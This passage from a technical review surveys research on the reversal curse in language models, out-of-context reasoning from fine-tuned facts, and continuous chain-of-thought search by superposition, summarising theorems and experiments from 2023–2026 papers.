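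The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, to represent what a model might learn about the two words in earlier training. The method needed changes to work on a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 100 random couples. With forward facts alone, it got none of the reversals right, and adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. To raise accuracy to about 50%, they had to add "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead and repeat the forward facts six times. This sentence is fairly close to stating the reversal, since the model only has to replace "Alice's husband" with "Bob".

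Accuracy was nearly 100% for names of one token, which were numbers, but 10% for names of three tokens. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, and the main experiments used the best value. Even so, some success without reversed facts shows that next-token training can train the reverse weights. Ma and colleagues also prove that their version of the task is equivalent to out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from facts learned in training. Zhu had studied this kind of reasoning in 2025.

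### Changing the data or the objective

Most other remedies give the model direct practice at predicting A from B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. Zhu and colleagues worried that such changes might harm performance on other tasks, but Golovneva and colleagues report better results on standard tasks for the same amount of data, and far better results on reversals for the same amount of computation.

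Reversed training text must keep names intact to be useful. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on made-up pairs of multi-token keys and values. Ordinary next-token training gave 0% accuracy when the model had to retrieve a key from its value, and so did adding copies with the tokens in reverse order. Such copies train a model to write "Smith Tom" rather than "Tom Smith" after his wife's name. Reversing the order of whole entities, while keeping the tokens within each one in their original order, solved the task.

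Kitouni and colleagues blame the reversal curse on the training objective. The probability of two tokens occurring together can be written as P(A) · P(B | A) or P(B) · P(A | B). The two products are equal for the true probabilities, but next-token training on "A B" teaches only the first. They had much more success with an objective that hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trains the model to fill them in. The model reached 100% in both directions on the retrieval task and 68% on the harder task of naming a fictional person from their date of birth. Hiding a fixed share gave only about 20% on the retrieval task, partly because the model rarely had to produce a whole name at once.

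Lv, Zhang and colleagues had already found evidence for the same view in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. These findings are consistent with Zhu's theory, which also traces weight asymmetry to next-token prediction with the cross-entropy loss.

Zhu and colleagues objected to symmetric training because a model might learn "tall is John" from "John is tall". Kitouni and colleagues found a similar problem with relations that do not run both ways. When they reversed whole entities without marking the reversed text, the model gave the wrong entity in 44% of cases. Adding simple markers around the reversed text reduced this to zero.

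### Diffusion models and the missing weight

The strongest support for weight asymmetry comes from masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens and can write text in any order. Such a model might see "A is B" with A hidden and learn to predict A from B. But the blank comes before B in that example and after B in the reversed question, "B is ___". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026) argue that hiding tokens does not by itself explain why training on one order helps with the other.

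Their explanation uses the same kind of matrix as Zhu's. Training a model to fill the blank before B raises the weight from B to A, while next-token training on "A is B" does not change that weight. If the model stores the weight independently of word order, it can also use it to answer the reversed question. In their one-layer experiments, diffusion models got between 34% and 56% of reversals right, while a next-token model got none right.

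Jeon and colleagues then changed only how the model encodes position. In sequences of ten tokens, a method that mixes position into the stored content gave 11.5% accuracy on reversals. The rotary method common in current models, which affects only attention, gave 43.1%, and a simpler method that adjusts attention by distance gave 99.8%. This is a good test of the theory, which predicted the order of the results. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, the probability of the correct reversed answer also rose during fine-tuning on forward facts alone, though it stayed below the forward probability.

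Coda-Forno and colleagues provide further evidence for the theory. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, on examples that show a fact with some words hidden and then the full fact. This raised accuracy on reversals from near zero to 45% for fictional celebrities and 17% for nonsense words. When they never hid A, so that the model never had to work it out from B, accuracy fell to 0%.

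They also examined how models store the two directions after such training. The internal vectors for a fact and its reversal stayed far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. The remedy seems to have made the models store the reversal as a separate fact instead of connecting it to the original, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection.

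A different remedy uses models' ability to reverse facts in their prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had models draw conclusions from facts in the prompt, then added those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalization on several tests.

The 2026 fine-tuning experiments used fairly small models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3 4B, so they do not show how often the largest current chatbots fail to reverse facts. Those chatbots can also look up a fact, which puts the fact in the prompt, where the reversal curse does not apply.

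## How models reach unstated conclusions and reason without words, 2025 and 2026

A year before Ma and colleagues linked the reversal curse to out-of-context reasoning, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied that kind of reasoning in *Generalization or Hallucination?* They asked why fine-tuning a model on new facts lets it draw correct conclusions from them but also makes it prone to false ones, and argued that one mechanism causes both. Yixiao Huang, Zhu and Tianyu Guo contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

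Suppose a model learns from separate sentences that Ann lives in Paris, that Ann speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. It will tend to conclude that Raul speaks French, which is a sound guess. If the second fact is instead that Ann codes in Java, the model will tend to conclude that Raul does too.

Huang and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using invented people. Each test paired five facts with five conclusions. The training data gave the fact for every person but the conclusion for only 20%. For the others, the team ranked the matching conclusion among ten candidates, with rank 0 for the most probable. With real pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13. With four kinds of made-up pairs, such as countries with programming languages or sports with music, it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55.

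A model that knew only that the answer was a language would average 2. Of the 20 results for made-up pairs, 17 were better than that. Two of the three exceptions came from a test that matched cities with the wrong languages, where the models' earlier knowledge favored other answers.

"Hallucination" is a rather harsh word for this, because the pattern has no exceptions in the training data. Everyone in a given city whose programming language is stated uses the same one. It is worrying that only four fully described people per pair were enough evidence for the models.

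### Two matrices or one

An attention layer multiplies the information passing through it by two matrices, called the value and output matrices. Only their product affects the result, so theorists often replace the two with a single matrix. Zhu's 2024 theorem on the reversal curse uses this simplification. Huang and colleagues prove that both versions can represent the same functions, but training leads them to different solutions.

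With separate matrices, each person and each answer has its own trainable vector, and the score for a pair depends on how well the two vectors align. Training on Ann's two facts moves the vectors for Paris and French toward hers. Training on Raul's fact then moves his vector toward the one for Paris, which now resembles the one for French. His score for French therefore rises, although no training sentence links him to French. With a single matrix, the score for Raul and French is a separate number, and nothing in the data raises it above his score for Japanese.

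The same effect appears in the quantities that training tends to minimize. Suppose a two-by-two table scores Ann and Raul against Paris and French, and the data require every score except Raul's for French to be 1. Training a single matrix favours a small sum of squares, which is 3 if Raul's score for French is 0 and 4 if it is 1, so the score stays at 0. Training two matrices favours a small nuclear norm, which is lower when that score is also 1, as in the identity-bridge example, so the score rises to 1.

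The theorem concerns the margin, or the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of a wrong one. If training gives the stated facts a margin of at least 1, the unstated conclusions get at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people per pair with a stated conclusion and m_test the number without one. For the 1:4 ratio in the language-model tests, this is 0.5. With a single matrix, the margin over other conclusions of the same kind is exactly 0. In an experiment with 80 people and a one-layer model, both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices drew the missing conclusions. The proof for separate matrices keeps attention fixed, so it offers a plausible explanation for large models but doesn't establish one.

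This makes the 2024 theorem look more dependent on its simplifications. Huang and colleagues warn that merging the matrices can change what a model learns, but they did not test reversals. Ma and colleagues proved that separate matrices alone do not remove the reversal curse when the data contain only forward facts, and so nobody in Ann's role.

The identity bridge fills that gap. In their proof that the two tasks are equivalent, Ma and colleagues treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as two subjects that share a fact, the name Bob. The data include the fact that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and the model carries this over to Bob, just as it carries French over from Ann to Raul.

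### A search inside one vector

A model can also reach an unstated conclusion by writing out the steps, but each written token commits it to one option. Zhu's 2025 work on reasoning includes *Token Assorted*, which replaces part of the written reasoning with abstract tokens, and *GSM-Agent*, which makes models search for the facts they need to solve school maths problems. His main theoretical results concern Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A Coconut model reasons in a continuous chain of thought, feeding its output vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token and reading that.

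Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, study it on graph reachability. The prompt lists one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two candidates, and the model has to say which candidate the start leads to. Suppose the links are R→A, R→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, D→T and X→U, the start is R, and the candidates are T and U. A written search that goes to A first hits a dead end at C and has to turn back. A continuous thought can hold every node reached so far:

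| Step | Written search | Continuous thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (R + A + B) / √3 |
| 2 | C, a dead end | (R + A + B + C + D) / √5 |
| 3 | back to B | (R + A + B + C + D + T) / √6 |
| 4 | D | |
| 5 | T | |

Each letter stands for that node's vector. In the thought after three steps, T has a weight of 1/√6 (about 0.41) and U has a weight of 0, so the answer is T.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this. In the first layer, the token that marks the end of each link copies in the link's two nodes. In the second, the current thought attends to every link whose starting node it contains and adds the node at the other end. A final operation removes noise and makes the weights equal. If V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, and u_v is the vector of node v, the thought after c steps is

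t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c.

The main theorem is that one fixed set of weights solves every graph up to a given size in D continuous steps, where D is the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between connected nodes). The best known result for a fixed-depth transformer using written steps is on the order of n² steps for n nodes. For a graph with 30 nodes and a diameter of 4, that is 4 continuous steps compared with roughly 900 written ones.

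Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, so this comparison is less decisive than it looks. Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work. The continuous method also needs vectors whose number of dimensions grows with the vocabulary. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reaches a similar contrast for computations arranged as a graph without loops. A number of written steps proportional to the graph's size is enough for these computations, while the number of continuous steps need only grow with the graph's depth.

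### The trained model

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. To see what weights training produces, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on part of ProsQA, a set of reachability puzzles from the Coconut paper, with solutions of three or four steps. Coconut reached nearly 100% accuracy. Models with written reasoning or none got about 75%, and a 12-layer model with written reasoning got 83%. Guessing would get 50%. However, the models with written reasoning were trained only on correct paths. They had to identify the right branch before writing it down and never learned to try a branch and turn back, so these figures don't show how well a model could do if it searched in writing.

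The internal measurements match the construction fairly well. At the first step, links from reached nodes got an average attention score of 2.12, against 0.04 for other links. The thoughts were also more similar to the vectors of reached nodes than to those of other nodes. But the mixture was far from even. By the fourth step, the model was still searching broadly but strongly favored the correct path, whose links scored 2.23, against 0.61 for links from the newest nodes in general and 0.29 for links from all reached nodes.

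That preference is understandable, since training showed the model one correct path per puzzle. It is less clear why the model kept the other branches. In a variant, Zhu and colleagues replaced the correct next node with a random node at the same distance from the start. This model was also nearly perfect and searched in a similar way.

### Why the other branches survive

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on training dynamics in *Emergence of Superposition* (ICLR 2026). They track the index-matching logit μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links that start from nodes it contains. At μ = 0, all links get the same attention and the search makes no progress. If μ is very large, the model concentrates entirely on whichever node has the most links leading to it.

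For Coconut training they derive

rate of change of μ ∝ d* − F(μ).

Here d* is the number of links from reached nodes to the next node on the demonstrated path, and F(μ) is the average of that number over the nodes the model predicts. A larger μ shifts the model's predictions toward nodes with more incoming links, so F rises with μ. Training stops raising μ once F equals d*.

In the graph above, the first thought contains R, A and B. Two links lead from these nodes to C and one leads to D. The demonstrated path goes to D, so d* = 1. With eight nodes, the formula shows that μ settles at about 1.36, and the model then gives C a probability of 24% and D 11%. At μ = 10 it would give C 99% and D, the correct branch, only 0.3%.

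The logit stays bounded whenever some other node has more incoming links than the correct one. If the correct node has the most, μ grows without limit. The same happens in a tree, where no node has more than one incoming link, but it does little harm there because the new branches are tied.

In the experiment, the gap in attention logits between links from the newest nodes and all other links rose and levelled off near 60 after about 125 passes through the data. The same pattern appeared for third and fourth thoughts before the model had trained on them. Final accuracy was 96.2%.

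The theory explains this levelling off better than it explains superposition. Its simplified attention is linear, so C gets exactly twice D's weight in the next thought for any positive μ. The 99% arises only when a softmax turns the weights into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also prove that μ grows without limit if training rewards every reachable node, and they saw the logit gap keep rising in a variant of that training. Yet the earlier model, which had a similar objective and was trained on random nodes at the right distance, also kept its branches. A bounded logit may help the model keep several candidates, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

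The analysis also assumes that the previous thought is already a good mixture and that each step has its own training signal. In *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, Gu and Fu (2026) prove that evenly weighted mixtures emerge on certain random graphs if every intermediate thought is scored during training. If only the last thought is scored, the signal to earlier steps fades before the model learns them. For three steps, their theory predicts a cosine similarity between the final thought and the ideal mixture of 0.71 with the intermediate scores and 0.35 without them. They measured 0.69 and 0.37.

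### Superposition in pretrained models

All these models were trained from scratch on graph puzzles. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) asked whether language models already trained on ordinary text work the same way, and mostly found that they do not.

They began with Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training. It feeds a model an average of the vectors of likely next tokens, weighted by probability. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, replacing one such mixture with its most likely token hardly changed the internal vectors (average cosine similarity 0.996). This is partly because the mixtures were, on average, already close to a single token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about that of a 95–5 split between two tokens. But mixtures with equal weights also collapsed toward a single token in the middle layers. In Pythia-1B,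 the tendency to settle on one token in the last layers grew gradually during pretraining.

They then used the original Coconut method to fine-tune GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA. GPT-2 scored 99.0% both with and without its continuous thoughts, and removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in any of the four models. When the researchers converted GPT-2's thoughts into token probabilities, the final answer dominated from the first step. The model had apparently worked out the answer while reading the question and kept it through the later steps.

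Two-layer models trained from scratch behaved as Zhu's theory predicts. Their intermediate thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node and some to its wrong neighbours. Average accuracy over three runs was 96.0% with the thoughts and 30.9% without them. The lower figure is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two candidates, so the models must often have named neither. The test for the fine-tuned models compared only the two candidates, so their drop in accuracy is hard to compare directly with this one, though the difference is still very large.

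These findings limit how widely the theorems apply but do not contradict them, since the theorems concern what a transformer can represent and how a simplified one learns from scratch. Depth made a difference even in models trained from scratch. Averaged over three runs, a 12-layer model's accuracy was just 71.7% with the thoughts, and removing them lowered it by only 17 points, with wide variation. Width mattered more. Two-layer models scored 96.7% with 768 dimensions, 75.4% with 256 and 64.9% with 64, which fits the theory's requirement for wide vectors.

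### Pretraining or the training recipe?

Two other papers found the same weakness in Coconut. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing its continuous thoughts had little effect, unlike disturbing written steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) found that fine-tuned Coconut models need no reasoning tokens on ProsQA, although their continuous thoughts encoded reasoning steps on school maths problems.

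The two groups of models in Rizvi-Martel's comparison differed in their training targets as well as in pretraining, the more obvious explanation for their different results. The original method trains the model on all the remaining steps and the final answer at every stage, so the model can learn a shortcut and jump to the answer. The version for models trained from scratch, which comes from Zhu's work, trains the model on only the next node until the last stages. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. When models were trained on only the next step in early stages and data was also reused across stages, adding noise to the thoughts cut accuracy on ProsQA to about 4%, though every version tested scored at least 93.6% without noise. With only one of the two changes, accuracy stayed fairly high under noise, so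 the shortcut was still there.

A search-like pattern in the vectors is only weak evidence of search by itself, because the order of training could produce the pattern even if the model never used it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) therefore proposes controls, such as a model that has the same training stages and thought positions but doesn't feed vectors from one thought into the next.

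The puzzles can also contain clues to the answer. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test built from pairs of identical 20-node trees. The two candidates sit at the same place in each tree, so only their connection to the start distinguishes them. A two-layer model without intermediate steps scored 48.3%, no better than guessing, whereas Zhu's scored about 75% on ProsQA. Coconut scored 97.6%, or 99.9% when training moved to a harder stage only after the model had mastered the current one. Written reasoning scored 63.5%, again after training only on shortest paths.

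Gatmiry and colleagues also reached 99.9% by training on answers alone, using puzzles that gradually grew longer. Without that progression, the same kind of model got 47.8%, which is consistent with Gu and Fu's argument that a signal at the end of a long chain is too weak. The progression avoids this problem because each new chain is only one step longer than one the model already handles.

They then replaced early thoughts with noise. Accuracy collapsed when the model had to compute the later thoughts from the damaged ones, but stayed at about 99% when they restored the original last thought. Each thought therefore depends on the one before it, and the last one contains everything needed for the answer, as in Zhu's construction. The test does not show whether a thought holds all the nodes reached at once or some other summary of the search.
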